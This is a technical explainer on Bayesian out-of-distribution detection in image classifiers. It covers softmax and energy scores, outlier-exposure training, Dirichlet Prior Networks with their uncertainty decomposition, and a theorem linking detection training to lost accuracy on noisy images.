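# Separating uncertainty learning from classification in Bayesian out-of-distribution detection

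## Classifiers, unfamiliar inputs and how detection is trained and measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model is unlike the data the model was trained on. A network that sorts road scenes or medical scans into known categories will eventually receive an input that fits none of them, and by default it assigns one of its categories anyway. Many detection methods therefore train the network to give uncertain predictions on unfamiliar inputs, but this can make it worse at classifying blurred or noisy pictures of familiar things. Bayesian methods can avoid this conflict because they represent uncertainty about the class probabilities separately from the probabilities themselves, so detection can use the uncertainty and classification can use the probabilities. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024)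 proposed a method of this kind, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning, for image classifiers, which are used in nearly all experiments in this field.

### How a classifier arrives at a confident answer

An image classifier takes an image $x$ and returns one real number for each of its $K$ classes. These numbers, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

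$$F_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

A classifier with two classes, cat and dog, might assign a photograph of a cat logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 1 and −2 would give the same result.

The network learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, $-\log F_y(x)$, where $y$ is the correct label. The loss is 0.69 when the correct class has a probability of 0.5 and about 0.05 when it has a probability of 0.95. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so further training tends to widen the gap between the correct logit and the rest.

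The cat and dog probabilities must add up to one even for a picture of a truck, because the procedure has no "neither" option. If the truck happens to produce a cat logit three points above the dog logit, the output is 95% cat. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, traced such confidence to the exponential in the softmax, which turns modest differences between logits into large differences in probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted digit received an average probability of 91%.

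In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that as an input to a ReLU network is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the probability of one class tends to 1. ReLU networks are built from units that output zero for negative values and pass positive values on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, within each. An input that is scaled up eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the multiplier. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes have the same linear part in a region. The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a fixed range, so the evidence for images comes from experiments.

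### A noisy cat and a truck

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the labelled training data. An input can differ from ID data in two ways. A grainy photograph of a cat taken in poor light is a covariate-shifted input, because its class is known and only its appearance has changed. A truck is a novel-class input if none of the classifier's labels fits it. Papers often call such inputs semantic OOD data.

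The desired behaviour differs accordingly. The classifier should label the noisy cat as a cat, and the detector should flag the truck. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark for detection methods, adopt the same convention: a blurry dog still counts as in-distribution, since a dog is what the classifier ought to see in it. Most detection research leaves such pictures out of its tests altogether. When the OpenOOD team added corrupted, restyled and resampled ImageNet images to the familiar side, the task became markedly harder for all the methods they examined. (ImageNet is a collection of over a million photographs; its usual version has 1,000 classes.)

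### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a detection score $g(x)$ for each input and flags the input as unfamiliar when the score exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. Practitioners usually set $\gamma$ using only ID data, so that a chosen share of familiar inputs is not flagged.

The oldest standard score is the maximum softmax probability, with a minus sign so that higher values mean less familiar:

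$$g_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k F_k(x)$$

The softmax probability is an unreliable measure of confidence, as the 91% on noise shows. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it is still useful for ranking inputs, because novel-class inputs tend to receive somewhat lower values than correctly classified familiar ones.

The second standard score is the energy, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compute from the raw logits:

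$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Large logits give low energy. In the two-class example, the cat with logits 4 and 1 has an energy of −4.05. A truck with logits 1 and −2 has an energy of −1.05, although its class probabilities are identical to the cat's. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this sort from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image and a picture of a house number received maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The two scores are linked by

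$$\log \max_k F_k(x) = E(x) + \max_k f_k(x)$$

On familiar images, the first term on the right tends to be lower and the second higher, so part of the signal cancels in the softmax score.

Liu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training lowers the energy of familiar images because it raises the correct logit. This can only be a tendency, because cross-entropy does not determine the energy. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. The score's usefulness in an ordinary classifier is therefore an empirical regularity. For the same reason, the overall level of the logits is information that classification never uses.

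FPR95, one of two common measures of detection quality, is the share of novel-class inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. A lower FPR95 is better. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier receives 20 new photographs of cats and dogs and 10 pictures of other things. With an energy threshold of −3, the detector accepts 19 of the 20 cat and dog photographs, or 95%. If 4 of the 10 other pictures also have energies below −3, the detector accepts those too, and the FPR95 is 40%.

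AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random novel-class input gets a higher detection score than a random ID input. In the example, one pet picture and one other picture can be paired in 200 ways. If the other picture has the higher energy in 180 of these pairs, the AUROC is 90%. Random scoring gives 50%.

Readers who compare papers should check which class counts as positive in FPR95. Some authors treat the outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. The two versions can differ a good deal for the same detector, but AUROC is the same either way.

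### Detection benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Both scores now serve mainly as baselines. A typical benchmark treats one dataset as familiar and tests the detector on several others, which the survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) divides into near-OOD sets, with unseen but similar classes, and far-OOD sets, such as digits or textures. Among about 40 methods in OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues found none that was best on every benchmark. Even the advantage of energy over maximum softmax probability depends on the test. With a standard ImageNet classifier, energy reached an AUROC of 89.5% on far-OOD sets, compared with 85.2% for maximum softmax probability, but both reached about 76% on near-OOD sets.

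Later results are also mixed, and depend on the classifier's design and training. ASH is a 2023 post-hoc method, meaning that it works on a finished classifier without retraining it. It prunes the network's internal activations, and had the best ImageNet results of OpenOOD's post-hoc methods on ResNet-50, an older network design. On the newer Swin-T design, *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 45% for ASH, which is worse than chance. The paper's own new score had an average FPR95 of 39%, compared with 58% for maximum softmax probability. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they had been trained. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to the level of ordinary training, about 76%, and then declined slightly.

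How hard the problem looks depends heavily on which novel images are used. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested a strong recent classifier with 21 detectors and kept the best result for each dataset. The FPR95 was 1.2% on photographs of plants but 65% on the paper's own set of 655 images. These were mislabelled ImageNet pictures that show something outside the 1,000 classes, in just over half the cases a close relative of the labelled class.

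Test results can also be misleading for any detector that has seen examples of outliers. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted a linear detector to the last-layer features of classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, the 100-class companion of CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 94.5% when the outliers used for fitting and testing were different images from the same dataset. It fell to 74.7% when they excluded the whole test dataset from the fitting, below the 80.8% of a score that involved no fitting. Most of the apparent gain had come from recognising the dataset that the outliers belonged to.

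### Training with auxiliary outliers

The methods so far leave the classifier as it is. A stronger intervention is to show the network unfamiliar images during training. These auxiliary outliers need no labels, only the assurance that they belong to none of the known classes, and to make the test fair their classes should not overlap with those of the test outliers either. The general objective, in the form that Zhang and colleagues give it in their paper on Decoupled Uncertainty Learning, is

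$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log F_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim \text{outliers}}\big[L_{\text{reg}}(f(\tilde{x}))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The first term is the usual cross-entropy on labelled images, the second penalises the wrong kind of output on an outlier $\tilde{x}$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, chose as penalty the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output:

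$$L_{\text{uniform}}(\tilde{x}) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log F_k(\tilde{x})$$

It is smallest when every class has probability $1/K$. For the truck with 95% cat and 5% dog it is 1.55; at fifty-fifty it would be 0.69, the minimum for two classes. Existing CIFAR classifiers were trained for ten more epochs (passes through the data) with $\lambda = 0.5$, using outliers from a huge collection of small web images with the CIFAR pictures removed. AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. The outliers had to be varied and realistic. When noise-distorted images were used instead, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

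Liu and colleagues penalise energy instead of probability, with one margin for familiar images and another for outliers:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(\tilde{x}))^2\big]$$

Training penalizes a familiar image when its energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$ and an outlier when its energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$. The penalty therefore includes a term for ID data, which the general form leaves out. On CIFAR-10 the best margins were −23 and −5, which are far apart compared with the energies ordinary training produces. An outlier at the house number's energy of −7.11 would receive a penalty of 4.5, and a familiar image at −11.19 would receive one of about 139, so training also lowers the energy of familiar images a lot.

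Liu and colleagues compared the options on the same networks, with FPR95 averaged over six outlier datasets:

| Training | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Maximum softmax probability | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| Ordinary | Energy | 33.0% | 73.6% |
| Uniform penalty | Maximum softmax probability | 8.5% | 58.1% |
| Energy margin penalty | Energy | 3.3% | 47.6% |

Classification seemed to suffer very little from this. The error rate stayed near 5% on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it rose from 24.0% to 24.3% with the uniform penalty and 24.6% with the energy penalty. But these errors were measured only on clean test images, not on noisy ones such as a noisy picture of a cat.

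Independent tests also found a benefit for detection, though a smaller one. In OpenOOD v1.5, where training and test outliers have no classes in common, the uniform penalty raised near-OOD AUROC from 88.0% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, near-OOD AUROC rose by 1.5 points and far-OOD AUROC fell by about a point. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, compared six methods on photographs of plant disease and found that energy training performed best, again with no loss of accuracy on ID images. Lee and Kang's experiments did not include this kind of training, but their question still applies, because some of the gain may come from training outliers that resemble the test outliers.

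Both penalties act on the logits, which the classifier also uses to choose a label, so every update that improves detection also changes the classifier. The uniform penalty changes the class probabilities directly. The energy penalty could in principle raise the energy without changing the probabilities, by lowering every logit by the same amount, but nothing in the loss requires this.

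## How a Dirichlet distribution separates confidence from familiarity

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier returns 50% for each class. The picture may show an animal too blurred for anyone to identify, or it may show a truck. Malinin and Gales (2018) pointed out in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* that the class probabilities alone cannot separate these cases. For each image, Bayesian methods use a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The mean of that distribution is the prediction, and its spread can be small for the blurred animal and large for the truck even though the prediction is fifty-fifty for both.

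Such a distribution can come from many plausible settings of the network's weights, or from a single network that outputs the distribution directly.

### Averaging over the weights

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights $\theta$. A Bayesian neural network keeps a distribution over settings, the posterior, which Bayes' theorem derives from a prior $p(\theta)$ and the training data $\mathcal{D}$:

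$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

Ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, looks for the peak of this posterior under a Gaussian prior, as Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations*, explain. The Bayesian prediction averages over the whole posterior instead, in practice over $S$ sampled settings:

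$$p(y=k \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int F_k(x;\theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} F_k(x;\theta_s)$$

Two sampled networks might both give the blurred animal 50% cat and 50% dog, while for the truck one gives 90% cat and the other 90% dog. The average is fifty-fifty for both images, but only the predictions for the truck differ between networks. This difference reflects model uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the weights given limited training data.

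Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a modern network, so practitioners approximate it. The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian around the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss there. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at test time and treats each run as a sample. Deep ensembles train several networks from different random starting points. These methods usually need several passes through a network for each image. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026), a study of retinal photographs, used 30.

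Malinin and Gales had a more basic objection. The sampled networks should agree near the training data and disagree far from it, but the designer controls this only indirectly, through the choice of prior and approximation. They argued that this choice is hard to get right for networks with tens of millions of weights. For example, in their own experiments with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and pictures of house numbers as outliers, the disagreement between dropout samples gave an AUROC of 83.7%, while the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary network gave 90.1%.

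### Giving the network a Dirichlet distribution to output

Their alternative, the Prior Network, outputs the distribution over class probabilities itself. Write $\mu = (\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K)$ for one possible set of class probabilities. With three classes, all such sets form a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one class and the centre for equal probabilities. The network returns $K$ positive numbers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, which define a Dirichlet distribution over the triangle:

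$$\text{Dir}(\mu \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_{k}\Gamma(\alpha_k)} \prod_{k=1}^{K} \mu_k^{\alpha_k - 1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to all positive numbers and satisfies $\Gamma(z+1) = z\,\Gamma(z)$. The sum $\alpha_0$ is the precision.

The prediction is the mean of this distribution, and one step gives it. Multiplying the density by $\mu_k$ raises the exponent of $\mu_k$ by one, which leaves a Dirichlet shape with $\alpha_k + 1$ in place of $\alpha_k$. Only the constants in front differ, and their ratio is the answer:

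$$p(y=k \mid x) = \mathbb{E}[\mu_k] = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\Gamma(\alpha_0+1)} \cdot \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_k+1)}{\Gamma(\alpha_k)} = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}$$

Doubling every parameter doubles the precision $\alpha_0$ but leaves the mean unchanged. The variance of $\mu_k$ is $\bar\mu_k(1-\bar\mu_k)/(\alpha_0+1)$, where $\bar\mu_k$ is the mean, so with a higher precision the class probabilities vary less around the same prediction.

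The parameters also act like label counts. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) notes that the Dirichlet is the conjugate prior for class labels, so a Bayesian update on one label of class $k$ adds one to $\alpha_k$ and changes nothing else. Parameters of (80, 10, 10) therefore resemble a belief based on about a hundred labels, and (8, 1, 1) the same belief based on about ten. This analogy describes the shape of the distribution; a network does not literally count labels for each image, and the precision it predicts depends on the training loss.

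Malinin and Gales wanted a clear picture of a known class to give a sharp peak at one corner of the triangle. A familiar but ambiguous picture should give a sharp peak near the centre, and an unfamiliar one should give a flat distribution over the whole triangle.

### Splitting the total uncertainty

The total uncertainty of a prediction is the entropy of the mean class probabilities, $H(\bar\mu) = -\sum_k \bar\mu_k \ln \bar\mu_k$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches $\ln K$ when all classes are equally likely, which is 1.099 nats for three classes. The total splits into two parts:

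$$\underbrace{H(\mathbb{E}[\mu])}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(\mu)]}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{H(\mathbb{E}[\mu]) - \mathbb{E}[H(\mu)]}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Data uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual sets of class probabilities, the ambiguity that would remain even if we knew the right set. Mutual information is the rest of the total uncertainty, and it measures how much we would learn about which set is right by seeing the label. It is never negative because the entropy of the averaged probabilities is at least as high as the average entropy of the individual sets.

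The same split works for both routes. For the two networks that disagree about the truck, each 90% and 10% output has an entropy of 0.325 nats and their fifty-fifty average has 0.693, so the mutual information is the difference, 0.368 nats. For the blurred animal, it is zero. Mutual information measures model uncertainty when the spread comes from the weights. When the spread comes from a Dirichlet output, Malinin and Gales use mutual information to measure distributional uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the class probabilities because the input is unlike the training data. Many papers call either quantity "epistemic".

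Sampled weights give only an estimate of these quantities, but a Dirichlet gives them exactly. The appendix to *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* contains the derivation. It starts from the standard result $\mathbb{E}[\ln \mu_k] = \psi(\alpha_k) - \psi(\alpha_0)$, where $\psi$, the digamma function, is the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$ and is close to the logarithm for large arguments. Entropy requires the average of $\mu_k \ln \mu_k$. The extra factor $\mu_k$ again adds one to $\alpha_k$, and therefore to $\alpha_0$, and brings out a constant, the mean $\bar\mu_k = \alpha_k/\alpha_0$:

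$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_k \ln \mu_k] = \bar\mu_k\,\big[\psi(\alpha_k+1) - \psi(\alpha_0+1)\big]$$

Summing over the classes and changing the sign gives the data uncertainty:

$$\mathbb{E}[H(\mu)] = \sum_{k} \bar\mu_k\,\big[\psi(\alpha_0+1) - \psi(\alpha_k+1)\big]$$

Subtracting this from the total gives the mutual information between the label $y$ and the class probabilities:

$$I(y;\mu) = \sum_{k} \bar\mu_k\,\big[\psi(\alpha_k+1) - \psi(\alpha_0+1) - \ln\bar\mu_k\big]$$

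A third measure, differential entropy, ignores the label and describes how widely the Dirichlet density itself spreads over the triangle:

$$h(\alpha) = \sum_{k} (\alpha_k - 1)\,\big[\psi(\alpha_0) - \psi(\alpha_k)\big] + \ln \frac{\prod_{k} \Gamma(\alpha_k)}{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}$$

Unlike ordinary entropy it can be negative. It is highest for the flat distribution, where every parameter equals 1.

The table applies these formulas to five outputs of a three-class network. The first three have the same mean, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and in the last two, all classes are equally likely.

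| Parameters | Precision | Total uncertainty | Data uncertainty | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 10, 10) | 100 | 0.639 | 0.629 | 0.010 | −4.2 |
| (8, 1, 1) | 10 | 0.639 | 0.555 | 0.084 | −2.6 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 1 | 0.639 | 0.280 | 0.359 | −13.1 |
| (100, 100, 100) | 300 | 1.099 | 1.095 | 0.003 | −4.5 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 | −0.7 |

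A classifier that uses only the mean treats the first three rows identically. It picks the first class with 80% probability, and its total uncertainty stays at 0.639 nats. But as the precision falls from 100 to 1, mutual information grows from about 0.010 to about 0.36, and data uncertainty shrinks by the same amount. A detector can use this difference to flag the third row without changing the prediction.

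An approximation shows why precision does most of the work. Toure and Stephens, working with sampled weights, showed that mutual information is roughly half the sum, over classes, of each probability's variance divided by its mean. Inserting the Dirichlet variance makes the mean cancel:

$$I(y;\mu) \approx \frac{K-1}{2(\alpha_0+1)}$$

For the first row this gives 0.0099, almost the exact value. It is accurate only when the distribution is tight. At a precision of 1 it gives 0.5, but the true value is 0.36.

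### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

The last two rows of the table correspond to the blurred animal and the truck, now with three classes. The output (100, 100, 100) puts nearly all its weight on class probabilities close to one third each, so nearly all of its 1.099 nats of total uncertainty are data uncertainty. The output (1, 1, 1) gives the same prediction, but every set of class probabilities is equally plausible, so its mutual information is 80 times as large. A detector based on total uncertainty would give both inputs the same score.

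Malinin and Gales demonstrated the difference by training a small Prior Network on three overlapping clouds of artificial points, one for each class. The entropy of the prediction was high both where the clouds overlapped and far from all of them, so it could not separate ambiguous points from unfamiliar ones. Differential entropy was low throughout the training region, including the overlap, and high outside it.

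### Where the measures disagree

Mutual information rises steadily down the first three rows of the table, but differential entropy rises and then falls sharply, from −2.6 to −13.1. Parameters below 1 cause this drop by concentrating nearly all the density in a few tiny regions at the corners and edges of the triangle. A typical draw from Dir(0.8, 0.1, 0.1) therefore puts nearly all its probability on one class, usually the first but sometimes another, and this variation between draws makes mutual information high. With the mean held at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), differential entropy peaks at a precision of about 9 and falls as precision drops below that.

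The Dirichlet with parameters (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) is therefore more uncertain than (1, 1, 1) by mutual information but less uncertain by differential entropy. The flat distribution, (1, 1, 1), has the highest differential entropy of any Dirichlet over three classes.

Malinin and Gales found that the measures can also disagree widely in practice. They trained a Prior Network on handwritten digits and tested whether it could detect characters from other alphabets. Without added noise, all the measures had an AUROC of at least 99.5%. When they added strong random noise to the training and test images, differential entropy still reached 99.8%, but the entropy of the prediction fell to 51.8%, about the level of guessing, and mutual information fell to 22.3%. An AUROC that low means that mutual information usually ranked the digits as less familiar than the outliers. Parameters below 1 on the noisy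 digits and close to 1 on the other characters would produce such a reversal, but this explanation is a conjecture.

In their paper on Decoupled Uncertainty Learning, Zhang and colleagues rely on the property that distributional uncertainty can be high while total uncertainty is low. Mutual information cannot be high in absolute terms when the total is low, because it is part of the total. For a mean of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the total is 0.112 nats, so mutual information stays below the 0.265 nats of the flat Dirichlet distribution, however low the precision.

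Differential entropy has no such ceiling by definition, but it also depends on the mean. With the same confident mean, it reaches at most about −7.2, which is below the −4.5 of the familiar but ambiguous (100, 100, 100). Malinin and Gales acknowledge that differential entropy partly captures data uncertainty. Of the quantities in the table, only precision can take any positive value whatever the mean is. Precision fully satisfies the property that Zhang and colleagues need. The other two measures satisfy it in a weaker sense, because their values can still move up or down for one image with a fixed prediction.

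### The free direction in the logits

An ordinary classifier already has room for a precision. Its logits can be negative and Dirichlet parameters cannot, so a common choice is to take exponentials, $\alpha_k = e^{f_k(x)}$. The mean is then exactly the softmax output:

$$\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0} = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = F_k(x)$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies each $\alpha_k$ by $e^c$. The factor cancels in the mean but not in the precision, which becomes $e^c\alpha_0$. The logarithm of the precision is a familiar quantity:

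$$\ln \alpha_0 = \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)} = -E(x)$$

This is the energy score of Liu and colleagues with its sign reversed, so high energy and low precision are the same property of the logits.

In the earlier example, the cat's logits of 4 and 1 give parameters of about 54.6 and 2.7, and a precision of 57.3. The truck's logits of 1 and −2 give parameters of about 2.7 and 0.14, and a precision of 2.9. Both distributions have a mean of 95% cat and a total uncertainty of 0.19 nats, but the mutual information is about 0.008 nats for the cat and 0.077 nats for the truck.

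Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, had described the same "extra degree of freedom" in a classifier's logits. They treated the sum of the exponentials of the logits as an unnormalised probability density over images, so that a large sum marks an image as typical of the data. A master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), compares this interpretation of the sum with its interpretation as a Dirichlet precision. Neither interpretation makes the sum informative by itself. Malinin and Gales note that cross-entropy training leaves the precision undetermined, and the same is true of the energy. A network needs an additional training signal before its precision reliably separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

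Algebraically, separation is possible without additional outputs. A classifier returns $K$ numbers, but the class probabilities sum to one and so require only $K-1$, which leaves one for the precision.

### Is the Dirichlet route Bayesian?

Researchers disagree about whether to call the Dirichlet approach Bayesian. Zhang and colleagues call it the "Bayesian framework" and contrast it with non-Bayesian classifiers, which turn logits directly into probabilities. Kristiadi and colleagues reject the label in *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations*, where they count Prior Networks among methods that are "neither Bayesian nor post-hoc". In *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021) describe the Dirichlet as the output of a non-Bayesian network and say its Bayesian interpretation is unclear because the training loss is custom.

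The Prior Network papers give mixed evidence on whether the method is Bayesian. Malinin and Gales took "inspiration from Bayesian approaches", yet they compared their network with "other non-Bayesian methods", which classes it as non-Bayesian. A follow-up, *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018), introduces the direct Dirichlet output with the words "Unlike Bayesian approaches".

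The disagreement comes down to one factor in the full model that Malinin and Gales wrote down:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \iint \underbrace{p(y \mid \mu)}_{\text{data}}\; \underbrace{p(\mu \mid x, \theta)}_{\text{distributional}}\; \underbrace{p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}_{\text{model}}\; d\mu\, d\theta$$

This model represents all three kinds of uncertainty. To simplify the computation, Malinin and Gales then replaced the last factor, the posterior over the weights, with a single estimate of the weights, assuming that this is good enough with sufficient data and suitable regularisation. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) makes the same assumption explicit when it derives the formula for mutual information. The method still looks Bayesian because it averages over $\mu$, but it no longer uses Bayes' theorem to combine a prior with the training data. For this reason, Shen,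 Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, switch to what they call frequentist notation for such networks.

Kristiadi and colleagues have the better case on the word itself. The formulas for the mean, the precision and the mutual information hold under either name. But the spread of a weight posterior follows from the prior and the data and normally narrows as data accumulate, whereas the training loss determines the spread of a Dirichlet output. Shen and colleagues argue that a network with fixed weights learns a spurious distributional uncertainty.

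*Being a Bit Frequentist*, by Kristiadi and colleagues, also uses a Dirichlet in one variant of a fully Bayesian method. This variant gives each outlier a label with equal probability for every class and uses the Dirichlet as the likelihood of such labels, within a posterior over the weights. The Dirichlet's parameters are $\alpha_k = \gamma F_k(x)$, with the precision $\gamma$ set in advance. Because the precision is the same for every image, it carries no information about familiarity, and any signal for detection has to come from the class probabilities and the spread of the weights.

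## Why training for detection can damage classification

Liu and colleagues found that training on auxiliary outliers barely reduced accuracy on clean test images. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on Decoupled Uncertainty Learning, measured accuracy on noisy images too. Fine-tuning their CIFAR-10 classifier on outliers with the uniform penalty reduced its accuracy on noisy images from 87% to 73%, while its accuracy on clean images stayed at 96%. They attribute the loss to a "sensitive-robust dilemma". The penalty trains the network to make uncertain predictions on unfamiliar images, and a noisy picture of a cat may count as unfamiliar too. They support this explanation with a theorem about the uniform penalty and a less formal argument about the energy penalty.

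### A lower bound on the loss for noisy images

The theorem needs a measure of how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. Zhang and colleagues use the total variation distance:

$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k - q_k|$$

It runs from 0 to 1. The distance between a prediction of 95% cat and 5% dog and a fifty-fifty prediction is 0.45.

A network design allows many classifiers, one for each setting of the weights. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of them, and let $F_f(x)$ be the class probabilities that classifier $f$ gives for image $x$. The disparity discrepancy between two distributions of images, $P$ and $Q$, is

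$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(P, Q) = \sup_{f, f' \in \mathcal{H}} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\text{TV}(F_f(x), F_{f'}(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\text{TV}(F_f(x), F_{f'}(x))\big] \Big)$$

To find the discrepancy, one would search all pairs of classifiers for the pair that disagrees much more on $P$ than on $Q$. If it is small, any two classifiers that agree on $Q$ must also nearly agree on $P$.

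Write $S$ for the distribution of covariate-shifted inputs, such as noisy cats, and $N$ for the distribution of novel-class inputs, such as trucks. The theorem states that for every classifier in $\mathcal{H}$

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[-\ln F_y(x)\big] \;\geq\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{N}\Big[\sqrt{L_{\text{uniform}}(\tilde{x}) - \ln K}\Big] - 2\, d_{\mathcal{H}}(S, N)$$

The left side is the average cross-entropy on noisy images, and the constant $C$ does not depend on the classifier. As training brings the uniform penalty down to its minimum, $\ln K$, the middle term vanishes and the lower bound on the loss rises.

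### How the proof works

The proof starts with the outliers. The penalty equals $\ln K$ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution $U$ to the prediction, where $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/q_k)$. Pinsker's inequality says that this divergence is at least twice the squared total variation distance. Therefore

$$\text{TV}(F_f(\tilde{x}), U) \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(L_{\text{uniform}}(\tilde{x}) - \ln K\big)}$$

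and a low penalty forces the prediction on an outlier to be nearly flat.

The next step carries this flatness over to the noisy images. Let $f^*$ be the classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ whose predictions are closest to uniform on $S$ and $N$ together, and let $\kappa$ be the sum of its two average distances from uniform. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so on noisy images the distance from $f$ to uniform is at most the distance from $f$ to $f^*$ plus the distance from $f^*$ to uniform. By the definition of the discrepancy, the average distance from $f$ to $f^*$ on noisy images exceeds the one on outliers by at most $d_{\mathcal{H}}(S,N)$. A second use of the triangle inequality, now on the outliers, gives

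$$\mathbb{E}_S[\text{TV}(F_f, U)] \leq \mathbb{E}_N[\text{TV}(F_f, U)] + d_{\mathcal{H}}(S, N) + \kappa$$

What remains is to show that flat predictions on noisy images cause a high loss. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality states that $\text{TV}(p,q) \leq \sqrt{1 - e^{-\text{KL}(p \| q)}}$. Since $1 - e^{-z} \leq z$ and $2\sqrt{z} \leq z + 1$, it follows that $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \geq 2\,\text{TV}(p, q) - 1$. Now let $p$ be the true label distribution of a noisy image and $q$ the prediction. The triangle inequality gives $\text{TV}(p, F_f) \geq \text{TV}(p, U) - \text{TV}(F_f, U)$, so a prediction close to uniform must be far from a confident truth. Cross-entropy is this divergence plus the entropy of the true label. Averaging over $S$ and inserting the two earlier results yields the theorem, with

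$$C = 2\,\mathbb{E}_S[\text{TV}(p, U)] + \mathbb{E}_S[H(p)] - 1 - 2\kappa$$

### When the bound is informative

In their slides for the paper, Zhang and colleagues describe the theorem as holding "under mild conditions". The inequality holds very generally, but it constrains a classifier only when the discrepancy is small, which is a more restrictive condition.

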